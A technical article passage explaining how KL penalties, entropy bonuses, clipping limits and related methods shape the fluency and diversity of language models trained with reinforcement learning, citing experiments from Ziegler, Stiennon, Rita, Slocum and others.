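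A reward would have to be extremely selective to pick out this region by itself. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives its top score to only one string in a billion. About e^239 strings still get the top score, and if the score doesn't depend on fluency, only one in e^188 of those is ordinary text. Often it doesn't, because classifiers are trained on human writing, which doesn't teach them to give random strings lower scores.

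The KL penalty discourages gibberish but doesn't forbid it. Suppose the pretrained model gives a garbled string a probability of e^−260 and a typical text a probability of e^−72, and the garbled string's reward is 8 points higher. In the conditioned distribution, the garbled string is more likely than the typical text only when β is below 8/188, or about 0.043.

These counts describe where the high-reward strings are, but they don't predict which ones training will find. Training starts among ordinary texts, so it may find a readable text with high reward before it reaches any gibberish.

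Researchers sometimes loosely call the fluent region the "natural-language manifold". In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, like the surface of a sphere, but token strings are separate points with no such surface between them. Khalifa and colleagues instead use "manifold" to mean the set of all probability distributions that satisfy the constraints they impose.

A policy can diverge widely from the pretrained model and still write readable text. For example, if the pretrained model's perplexity is 20, a policy that always wrote the same typical, readable 24-token text would have a divergence of about 72.

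### Sentiment training with and without the penalty

The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels for 24 tokens in a positive tone. They gave three reasons for the KL penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it is part of the definition of the task. The third reason applies because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

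The third reason, which restates the claim about fluency, is that the reward model had little chance to learn that garbled text is bad. It was trained on the choices of labelers who were told to pick the most "positive and happy" continuation, in instructions that didn't mention grammar or sense. In the simplest version of the experiment, the labelers also saw only continuations written by the original model, so they never had to choose between a fluent text and a garbled one.

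To see what happens without the penalty, the researchers replaced human judgments with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. They trained one policy on this reward alone and printed two of its continuations for each of three passages. All six were the same text, which began "!! These These These sound flowed instantly". A second policy, trained with an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, produced six different continuations, but they were strings of words such as "instantly", "overwhelmingly" and "Liam". Both policies had an average reward of about 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

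The policy trained on reward alone had lost fluency and diversity, and it ignored the passage it was supposed to continue. The entropy bonus restored some diversity but no fluency, as one would expect if the policy lacked information about language.

The penalty let the researchers control how far a policy moved from the original model. Policies that moved further earned more reward but wrote less natural text. For small divergences, the researchers also estimated the highest reward possible at each level by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them using the formula for the conditioned distribution. The trained policies fell well short of that estimate after 2 million continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

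A modest divergence was enough for the task. After training on 5,000 human comparisons with the divergence held near 10, the new model produced continuations that labelers preferred to the original's in 88% of cases. A divergence of 10 is enough to restrict the pretrained model to texts with a property that only one in 22,000 of its texts has.

A model trained without the restraint can still produce readable text. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports a similar experiment on film reviews, with different limits on the divergence. Looser limits again gave more positive and less fluent text. With no limit, the model wrote stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review had said so far, so its output lost diversity and relevance more than grammar. The phrases are readable, probably because real reviews are full of them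 and training could find them easily.

### A bug that reversed the reward

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a bug that flipped the sign of the reward during training on human feedback. They write that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was optimized for negative sentiment while its output stayed close to natural language.

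The signs are confusing, because flipping the penalty once would have rewarded the model for moving away from natural language. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole training signal, including the penalty:

1. The correct objective is r − β · KL, which favours positive text that stays close to the pretrained model.
2. Flipping the whole signal gives −r + β · KL. This favours negative text and also favours distance from the pretrained model, so it should produce gibberish.
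3. Flipping the penalty a second time gives −r − β · KL. The preference for negative text remains, but the pull toward the pretrained model is back.

The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. With the reward reversed, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Labelers kept rating this output as very bad, and the reversed reward reinforced it. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

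The final objective has an optimum of the usual form, π0(x) · exp(−r(x)/β) / Z, so the reversed reward changed what the model wrote about, while the unreversed penalty kept it in ordinary English. The reward is unlikely to explain the fluency, because if the labelers had marked down incoherent text at all, the reversed reward would have encouraged it. However, this was a single accidental run, which the paper describes in one paragraph without samples or measurements.

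### When the reward includes fluency

Human judgments can cover the quality of the writing as well as its tone. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and asked labelers to consider whether each summary was clear and easy to read. They started from a GPT-3-style model that they had first trained to imitate human summaries, and they used that same model in the KL penalty. They listed two purposes for the penalty, preventing collapse and keeping the policy near text that the reward model had seen, and no longer listed coherence.

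They then varied the strength of the penalty while training against an early version of the reward model. Mild optimization, under a strong penalty, improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened further, labelers liked the summaries less even though the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human preferences.

The most heavily optimized policy they sampled had a divergence of 250. Its summary of a post asking what to do about a landlord who wouldn't repair a fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the printed summaries follow the same template: someone "stubbornly" does something, this is "negatively effecting" something else, and the summary ends with "pls halp" or a close variant. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the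 rough gist of each post.

The damage is milder than in the sentiment experiment. The reward model had learned enough about summaries to keep the policy on the subject, but not enough to give misspelled, formulaic English a low score. Tests of later reward models suggest similar gaps. When a post's title written once was compared with the same title written twice, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the single title higher 85% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 58% of the time.

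The imitation-trained model used in the penalty had the opposite weakness. It can keep a policy writing ordinary summaries, but its probabilities are a poor guide to which of those summaries is better. When the researchers compared pairs of summaries from their best policy, labelers preferred the one this model gave the higher probability 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. The reward model matched the labelers' preferences 62% of the time.

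A KL penalty may be less necessary when the reward is better. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks without a KL penalty. The models either continued positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, or summarized Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on several sets of human preferences. A larger language model then judged whether each text seemed natural.

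The film reviews turned into strings of praise such as "beautifully, beautifully beautiful and beautifully", and the judge rated only 9% of them natural. The summaries stayed readable, with 98% rated natural. The training settings were nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from the reward, as the researchers suggest, or from the starting model, which in the summary experiment had already been trained to follow instructions. However, the judge rated only 80% of the human summaries natural, and the researchers say its scores are mainly useful for detecting extreme failures. They didn't measure whether repeated summaries of the same post stayed diverse.

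Other models have also done well without the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several reasoning models trained this way, and *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports better translations without it.

### Learning to write from reward alone

A model could learn to write without pretraining if its reward contained enough information about language. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) came close to showing this with a model called ScratchGAN. Its generator started from random weights and was never trained to imitate text directly. The generator's reward came from a second network, the discriminator, which learned to tell generated sentences from real ones.

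Ranzato and colleagues had found that a random policy almost never writes anything that earns a useful reward. ScratchGAN's discriminator therefore scored the text after every word instead of only at the end of a sentence. The news corpus used to train ScratchGAN had a vocabulary of about 5,700 words, and an ordinary language model trained on it had a perplexity of 42. This means roughly one random word in 136 was plausible at each step, and a generator can find those words by trial and error.

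ScratchGAN reached a perplexity of 154 on real news sentences, compared with 5,725 for a random model. On a larger corpus of Wikipedia text, it did slightly better than the ordinary language model on a measure that combines quality and diversity. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, says that ScratchGAN's samples look realistic but that it relies heavily on engineering tricks, including very large batches. Some versions also used word representations that an earlier system had learned from text.

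So a pretrained language model isn't strictly necessary for fluency. But the discriminator had two advantages over a fixed sentiment classifier. It had learned what language looks like from the same kind of human text that a pretrained model imitates, and it kept learning during training, so a garbled string that earned a high reward at first could lose it later.

### Matching human rewards instead of beating them

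Human examples can restrain a policy in other ways. Paulus and colleagues did it by continuing imitation training alongside the reward. Rita and colleagues changed the reward itself. For each prompt x they took a human-written text y_h and gave the policy's text y the score

−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_h))²

If the human text has a reward of 2, the policy does best by also earning 2, and it loses as much by earning 3 as by earning 1. This removes the incentive to push the reward beyond what people achieve. The researchers used no KL penalty with this method. On the film reviews it did about as well as a carefully tuned penalty:

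| Film reviews | Average reward | Judged positive | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Pretrained model | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| Reward only | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Matching human rewards | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

The result shows that a policy can stay readable without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, but not that the pretrained model was unnecessary. The new score doesn't measure fluency, so a garbled string with exactly the right amount of praise would earn the maximum. The policy presumably stayed fluent because it began as a fluent model and the score didn't favor further change once its rewards matched the human ones. The researchers say that the method depends on the quality of the initial model.

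They also trained a model to continue Wikipedia articles, using only the average log-probability per token under a frozen copy of the original model as the reward. The policy copied the opening of the article over and over. Its text had a perplexity of about 1.2 under the original model, compared with 7.0 for the human articles, but the judge considered only 1% of it natural, so high probability under the pretrained model did not make the text readable. When they instead trained the policy to match the log-probability of the human articles, its perplexity was 7.0 and the judge considered 33% of its text natural, compared with 20% for the original model.

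Holtzman and colleagues had seen similar loops when they always picked GPT-2's most probable next token. The pretrained model can keep a policy readable only if training preserves the spread of the pretrained distribution as well as favouring texts to which the model assigns high probability.

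## How does an entropy bonus differ from a penalty toward the pretrained model?

A KL penalty toward the pretrained model rewards the policy both for spreading its probability widely and for writing text that is likely under the pretrained model. An entropy bonus rewards only the spread, so it keeps the output varied but gives fluent text no advantage over gibberish.

### Splitting the penalty in two

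Averaging the two logarithms in the divergence separately, and reversing the sign, gives

−KL(π‖π0) = H(π) + E[log π0(x)], with x drawn from π

Subtracting β times the policy's divergence from the pretrained model adds two terms to the reward, both with coefficient β. The first is an entropy bonus, given by the policy's entropy H(π), which is the average of −log π(x) over the policy's texts. The second is the log-prior term, the average log-probability of those texts under the pretrained model.

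The earlier pretrained model, with a perplexity of 20 and texts of 24 tokens, has an entropy of about 72 in natural-log units and a log-prior term of about −72, so the two cancel and the divergence is zero. A policy that always writes one typical text has the same log-prior term but no entropy, so its divergence is 72. A policy that writes random tokens has the highest possible entropy, about 260, but its log-prior term is below −260.

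The earlier example with four texts shows what each part does alone. The coefficient is 0.1 in the last three columns.

| Text | Reward | Reward alone | With entropy bonus | With log-prior term | With both (KL penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "We had a lovely evening" | 0.8 | 0% | 9.0% | 0% | 35.5% |
| B: "The soup was great" | 0.9 | 0% | 24.5% | 100% | 64.3% |
| C: "The bus was late" | 0.1 | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.05% |
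| D: "great great great great" | 1.0 | 100% | 66.5% | 0% | 0.09% |

The entropy bonus brings back A and B, but D remains the most common output. The log-prior term rules out D and then puts all the probability on B. Only the two together produce text that is both fluent and varied.

### What an entropy bonus aims for

With an entropy bonus of strength α, the objective is E[r(x)] + α · H(π). Since this amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution, as Khalifa and colleagues also note, the optimum is the conditioned distribution without π0:

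π(x) = exp(r(x)/α) / Z

One good reason to want this distribution is that it can match human preferences. Developers usually train reward models on human comparisons, assuming that the odds of people preferring one text to another are exp(r₁ − r₂). When α is 1, the policy produces the two texts in those odds, so if 70% of people prefer the first, the policy produces it 70% of the time that it produces one of the two. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that entropy with a coefficient of 1 is essentially the only regularizer with this property. A KL penalty lacks it because the pretrained model's probabilities for the two texts also affect the odds.

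But the property covers every possible text, including meaningless ones. Xiao and colleagues found that training with the entropy term alone failed to produce natural text, and they suggest the large number of meaningless strings as a possible cause. Their remedy uses the pretrained model to decide which term applies. Responses above a chosen probability under that model get only the entropy bonus, while all others get the ordinary KL penalty. The policy can then follow human preferences among plausible responses without treating gibberish as equally plausible.

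### Can a weaker bonus keep the text fluent?

A reward that favours fluent text could in principle make up for the missing prior. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about e^260 strings of 24 tokens, of which roughly e^72 look fluent. Suppose every fluent string earns 1 more than every garbled one. The fluent strings then have a combined weight of e^72 · e^(1/α), against about e^260 for the garbled ones. Fluent text is in the majority only if 1/α is above 188, so α must be below about 0.0053.

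At that setting, small differences in reward between fluent texts become enormous differences in probability. If one text's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the policy is e^18.8, or about 150 million, times as likely to write it.

| α | Share of output that is fluent | Effect of 0.1 extra reward on a fluent text's relative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 1 in 10^77 | 2.7 times |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 10^38 | 22,000 times |
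| 0.006 | About 1 in 2 billion | 17 million times |
| 0.005 | 99.9994% | 490 million times |

With an entropy bonus, no value of α gives mostly fluent text while keeping the effect of a 0.1 difference in reward small. Some variety can survive among texts with almost equal rewards, or if the lower-scoring texts are vastly more numerous. A KL penalty removes this conflict. If the pretrained model already writes fluent text 99% of the time, the conditioned distribution does so at least as often at any β, so β can be large enough that small differences in reward have little effect.

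Multiplying all the rewards by ten wouldn't help, since it would also multiply the differences between fluent texts. The reward would have to penalize gibberish about 188 times as heavily as an ordinary difference in quality, or about 1,880 times as heavily for texts of 240 tokens. A reward with such large penalties for unlikely strings would have much the same effect as the log-prior term.

The example assumes that training reaches the global optimum and that all gibberish earns the same reward. The threshold for α depends only weakly on the second assumption. If only one garbled string in a billion kept its reward and all the others scored far lower, the threshold would rise only from 0.0053 to 0.0060. If even one garbled string scored higher than every fluent text, a small enough α would make that string the most common output.

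### The log-prior term is one more reward

Without the entropy bonus, the objective is the average of r(x) + β · log π0(x). By the corner argument, the optimal policy always writes the text with the highest combined score. Most of Khalifa and colleagues' policies behaved similarly when the reward included the pretrained probability, settling on a single text.

Jaques and colleagues made the same point formally in their work on melodies. One version of their method added only the log-prior term to the reward and used Q-learning, so its policy always chooses the note with the highest estimated future reward. The other two versions used the full KL penalty, which also subtracts log π from the objective and so adds the entropy term. The optimal policy in those versions chooses notes at random, with better notes more likely.

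A deterministic policy is poorly suited to composing melodies, so for the log-prior version the researchers drew notes at random after training, giving notes with higher estimated rewards a higher probability. The variety in these melodies came from this extra step, not from the objective. Listeners liked them about as much as the melodies from the better of the two versions with the full penalty.

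Adding randomness only when sampling doesn't give the same distribution as including entropy in the objective. Suppose a melody can begin with note A, which has one good continuation, or note B, which has ten, and all eleven melodies have the same total score. Q-learning values a note by its best continuation, so A and B get equal values. Sampling from these values produces the melody that starts with A half the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The full penalty also accounts for the number of good continuations, so each melody has a probability of about 9%.

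### The likeliest text is often a bad one

When many texts have the same reward, the log-prior term selects the one with the highest probability under the pretrained model. That text may not be especially well written, because the most probable outcome of a random process can be very different from its typical outcomes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, although a typical sequence has about 40 tails.

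Translation programs, for example, normally use beam search, which keeps a limited number of probable partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable full translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search that always finds it. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

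In a test of a standard English-to-German model on 2,169 English sentences, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. The BLEU score was 30.3 with beam search and 2.1 with exact search, so the system worked well only because beam search often missed the most probable translation. With a larger, highly optimized model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

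With open-ended text, the usual problem is repetition. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search with 16 partial texts left GPT-2 Large stuck in a loop in 29% of passages, compared with 0.3% for human writing. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. They conjecture that just training larger models in the same way won't fix this, because people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing keeps using words that are somewhat hard to predict.

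Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, offer a different explanation, in which even a perfect model's most probable output can be terrible. If a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts, then each good abstract has a probability of about 10^−30 and each bad text has a probability of 10^−13. A perfect model would rank the bad texts first, but sampling from it would almost never produce one.

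Yoshida and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Out of 1,000 prompts, an empty response was the most probable output for 70.7% with LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions trained to follow instructions. This was more common for prompts with many acceptable answers. But when they searched a translation model and a story-writing model for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent once the length allowed a complete sentence. This may help explain why Khalifa and colleagues' policies, which wrote passages of fixed length, settled on readable web text rather than empty outputs.

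The log-prior term favours short texts because every extra token lowers the total. In the earlier example, a typical 24-token text has a log-probability of −72, which lowers the total by 7.2 points at β = 0.1. An empty text with a probability of one in a thousand lowers it by only 0.7. Without an entropy bonus, the longer text would need 6.5 more points of reward than the empty text to match its total. The bonus adds back all 7.2 points if the policy writes many such texts in their original proportions.

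### How training differs from the optimum

These results describe the best possible policy for each objective, and a real training run may produce a different one. One reason is that entropy bonuses usually act on next-token distributions. The entropy over whole texts is the sum of the next-token entropies, averaged over the beginnings the policy writes. But a typical program only adjusts the distributions at the points it has sampled, and doesn't credit a token for the variety it makes possible later.

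This changes the e^260 example considerably. Suppose that 20 tokens are fluent continuations at each step and that one wrong token loses the full reward of 1. A policy that is optimal over whole texts can make one mistake and then write random tokens, gaining entropy at every later step at no further loss of reward. A bonus on the current token alone doesn't count that later gain. There are about 2,500 times as many wrong tokens as fluent ones, and the logarithm of 2,500 is about 7.8. So as long as the rest of the text would stay fluent, the fluent tokens together get more probability than the wrong ones whenever α is below about 0.13.

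At α = 0.05, the chance of a wrong token would be about five in a million per step, and a text would be about seven times as likely as one with 0.1 less reward. A next-token bonus can therefore allow both fluency and variety if the reward reliably penalizes every mistake. The bonus does not preserve fluency if the reward ignores it, as many sentiment classifiers do.

Training also starts from pretrained weights, so the policy begins in the small region of fluent text, and a weak bonus may not move it far before training stops. But the policy can drift toward gibberish without sampling it. The program calculates entropy from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the bonus can raise the probability of unsuitable tokens that have never been tried. Small increases add up over a long text. If unsuitable tokens get 1% of the probability at each step, 79% of 24-token texts contain none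 of them, compared with fewer than 1% of 500-token texts. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the run with an entropy bonus ended in strings of unconnected words.

### Giving the two parts separate coefficients

Since the penalty has two parts, a developer can adjust them separately. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose the objective

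J(π) = E[r(x)] + α · H(π) + β · E[log π0(x)]

which has the optimum

π(x) = π0(x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty, and setting β to zero leaves only the entropy bonus. As α approaches zero with β fixed, the policy collapses onto the text with the best combined score. Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty is equivalent to increasing α. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses this combination to stabilize training, with a KL coefficient τ and an entropy coefficient c, which correspond to β = τ and α = τ + c.

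Slocum and colleagues want a larger α because typical values of β, between 0.01 and 0.1, greatly exaggerate majority preferences. If 80% of people prefer one response and 20% another, and the pretrained model finds them equally likely, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy produces the popular one 99.9999% of the time. Raising β would reduce the exaggeration but also pull the policy closer to the pretrained model. Raising only α is meant to add variety without that side effect.

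But the two settings aren't fully independent. The formula raises the pretrained probability to the power β/α, so a larger α makes the prior weaker relative to entropy. Suppose the pretrained model gives each of e^72 fluent texts a probability of e^−72, and each of e^260 garbled strings a probability of e^−300. The garbled strings then have a combined probability of only e^−40. If α is twice β, the formula takes the square root of each probability before rescaling. The fluent texts now have a combined weight of e^36 and the garbled strings e^110, so unless fluent texts get much higher reward, nearly all the output is garbled.

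Their trained models did much better than this calculation suggests. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, with β at 0.1 and α up to 11 times as large. More entropy eventually lowered quality, but even the most extreme setting didn't produce mostly nonsense. The training method, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), probably helped. DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs, each with one response that people preferred. The loss compares only the probabilities of those responses, so it never directly rewards the model for spreading probability over random strings.

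The usual way to get more variety from a trained model is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens every next-token distribution. Slocum and colleagues describe α/β as a temperature for whole texts. Raising it makes the texts' probabilities more equal but preserves their ranking, whereas raising the token temperature can change the ranking. In one comparison using short stories about a doctor, a model trained with ordinary DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 produced new names along with non-words and fragments of code, while a model trained with α/β = 2 produced variety with far fewer such errors.

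They then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. In all nine pairs, separate coefficients gave a better trade-off than raising the token temperature. In six of them, separate coefficients also beat every sampling method tested, including methods that exclude improbable tokens.

In mathematics, the extra variety helped only when the problems were hard and the model had many attempts. The table shows the share of school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once.

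| Difficulty | Attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | Separate coefficients, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

Raising α by even 10% relative to β lowered performance by about ten percentage points on easy problems with one attempt. It raised performance by about the same amount on hard problems with 128 attempts, where many of ordinary DPO's samples repeated the same answers. Separate coefficients had a less consistent advantage over raising the token temperature when the researchers also excluded tokens far less probable than the most likely one. With that filter, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems, and separate coefficients did best on the hard problems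 from MATH, a more difficult set.

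## Do entropy bonuses work when language models are trained?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026 on language models trained to reason, an ordinary entropy bonus with a small fixed coefficient usually changed accuracy very little, and a larger coefficient could reduce the output to meaningless text. More selective methods of keeping entropy high have often done better, but higher entropy doesn't reliably make a model more accurate or help it solve more problems.

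### A few moves or 100,000 tokens

Entropy bonuses are standard in reinforcement learning for games and robotics. Policy-gradient training reinforces only the actions the agent samples, so the agent can settle on a mediocre action before it has tried the best one. A bonus keeps the other actions likely enough to try. Trying them loses little reward when there are few actions and most of them do little harm. With four possible moves, for example, an agent that moves at random picks the best one a quarter of the time.

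A language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens at each step, and most of them would be wrong. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives an upper limit on how far a policy trained with a bonus can fall short of the best one. The part of this limit that comes from the bonus is

α · (T · log V − log N)

where α is the coefficient, T the number of steps, V the number of possible actions and N the number of optimal responses. With one optimal response, a game of 100 steps and four moves gives about 139α. A 3,000-token solution from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives about 34,500α. These are worst cases, not predictions, but they show why a coefficient that suits a game may be far too large for a language model.

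Shen also ran a simulated task with 100,000 actions. The bonus improved results when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only one or five were.

### What happens as the coefficient grows

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of an entropy explosion in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems without a KL penalty. With an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.001, entropy still fell early in training, and average accuracy on five benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% without a bonus. With a coefficient of 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40. On one competition problem, the model then spread its first-token probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, and its solution was mostly meaningless.

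Jiang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty compounds, because each odd token makes the next one harder to predict. The training algorithm can also make recovery difficult. When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so without a KL penalty only the entropy bonus still affects the policy.

The safe range depends on the setup. Shen trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family with a coefficient of 0.002. Entropy was steady at first but fluctuated widely after about 175 steps. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 45.2%, compared with 45.0% without the bonus. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning models, says that the same coefficient let entropy fall on math-only training data but made it explode when the data also included code.

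The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on how difficult the problems are. In *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several entropy coefficients. Moderate increases in the coefficient improved accuracy on competition problems but reduced it on school-level ones. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and responses became much longer.

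A bonus can also have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Higher coefficients preserved more entropy and made the model less overconfident. Training without a bonus raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them.

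### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

If the problem is that most tokens are wrong, one solution is to reward uncertainty only among plausible ones. Jiang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. At each position, keep the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, and rescale their probabilities to sum to one.
2. Calculate the entropy over these tokens, and use only the positions in each response where it is highest. These are often words such as "Then" that determine where the reasoning goes next.
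3. Penalize the squared difference between the average entropy at those positions and its value at the start of training. This replaces an open-ended bonus with a target.

They also tested the method with parts left out. Majority voting in the table means taking the most common answer among 8 or 32 sampled solutions, depending on the benchmark.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy with majority voting |
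|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary bonus, 0.001 | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| Full method | 46.1% | 54.6% |
| Without the limit on tokens | 43.1% | 49.2% |
| Without the limit on positions | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| Without the target | 30.6% | 44.3% |

The target mattered most. Without it, entropy rose too far even with a coefficient of 0.0001 and the bonus restricted to likely tokens at selected positions.

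One possible reason is that evening out the likely tokens also makes the unlikely ones more likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 9%, and all the others share 1%. If each token has its own logit, a bonus restricted to the top two lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount. By the time the two are equal, the others' share has grown to 1.7%. Repeated updates could therefore bring unsuitable tokens into the group that the bonus covers.

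Shen's version of the bonus leaves out the least likely third of tokens in one experiment and the least likely quarter in another, and adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy within a chosen range. This raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 46.8% for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 61.6% to 64.4% for another. With a constant coefficient, the restricted bonus scored about the same, but entropy and response length rose sharply during training.

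*PAEC* (2026) also restricts the bonus to likely tokens, and gives more weight to positions where the top two candidates are close in probability. Zhang and colleagues instead apply the bonus only to questions that the model usually gets wrong, and aim for a set fraction of the initial entropy. On four math benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 43.9% with ordinary GRPO. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts was also higher, at 72.5% compared with 64.0%.

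### DAPO's wider clipping limit

Another approach changes how far training can raise the probability of a rewarded token. PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from the same batch of responses. For each token, the training program divides its current probability by its probability when the model wrote the batch. If this ratio rises above 1.2 for a rewarded token, or falls below 0.8 for a penalized one, the program sets that token's gradient to zero. This rule, called clipping, keeps the model from changing too much based on old responses.

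The upper limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can't reach it because its probability can't exceed 100%. DAPO, a training method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Rare tokens that appear in correct responses can then gain more probability from each batch.

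When Jin and colleagues made this change to GRPO, the trained model's entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.018. Lowering the lower limit had the opposite effect, because it let training reduce the probabilities of unlikely tokens further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern after removing each limit, and concluded that suitable limits can prevent entropy collapse without a bonus or a KL penalty.

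*Magistral* reports that raising the upper clipping limit worked better than an entropy bonus on both of its datasets. The higher limit kept entropy up on the math dataset and let it fall on the one that combined math and code. It likely worked better because clipping affects only tokens the model has sampled, whereas a bonus also raises the probability of tokens it has never sampled.

### Adjusting the pressure during training

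Raising the clipping limit doesn't set a target for entropy, so entropy can still rise too far. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods that respond to the policy's current entropy. The first, ADAPO, starts from DAPO's limits, where the upper limit of 1.28 allows a margin of 0.28 above 1. ADAPO widens this margin by 5% whenever entropy is below its initial value and narrows it by 5% whenever entropy is above that value, while keeping the upper limit between 1.2 and 1.32.

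The second, REPO, changes the advantage of each sampled token according to how likely the token was. One version is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus but needs less memory, because it uses only the probabilities of sampled tokens. The version they tested, REPO-R, replaces the advantage A of a token with probability p by

A − ζ · |A| · log p

When ζ is 0.05, a rewarded token with a probability of 1% gets 23% more reinforcement than usual, and one with a probability of 90% gets only 0.5% more. REPO-R also makes penalties on rare tokens smaller. Unlike a bonus, it has no effect when every response in a group is equally good or bad, because A is then zero and so is the adjustment. The program doubles ζ when entropy is too low and halves it when entropy is too high, and can make ζ negative if entropy keeps rising.

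They tested these methods on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. The table shows averages over three runs with Qwen3 models. The entropy bonus also had an adjustable coefficient. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that makes only one update per batch and so doesn't need clipping.

| Training | Entropy change, 8B | Tasks completed, 8B | Entropy change, 32B | Tasks completed, 32B |
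|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −64% | 46% | −57% | 67% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | −6% | 48% | +27% | 71% |
| GRPO with REPO-R | −9% | 49% | +7% | 73% |
| DAPO | +40% | 51% | +298% | 73% |
| ADAPO | −2% | 53% | +102% | 78% |
| RLOO | +4% | 53% | −36% | 77% |

An adjustable bonus thus helped somewhat. REPO-R's small lead over it is within the variation between runs. With the larger model, RLOO did about as well as ADAPO even though RLOO reduced the model's entropy by more than a third. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, more entropy accompanied worse results. DAPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's entropy by 519% and scored 43%, while GRPO raised it by 40% and scored 51%.

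Preserving entropy had a clearer benefit when the researchers trained a model on a second task. Models first trained with GRPO on competition math learned AppWorld poorly, and the same happened with the tasks reversed. Models first trained with DAPO or REPO-R had kept more entropy and learned the second task better.

### Entropy collapse from rounding

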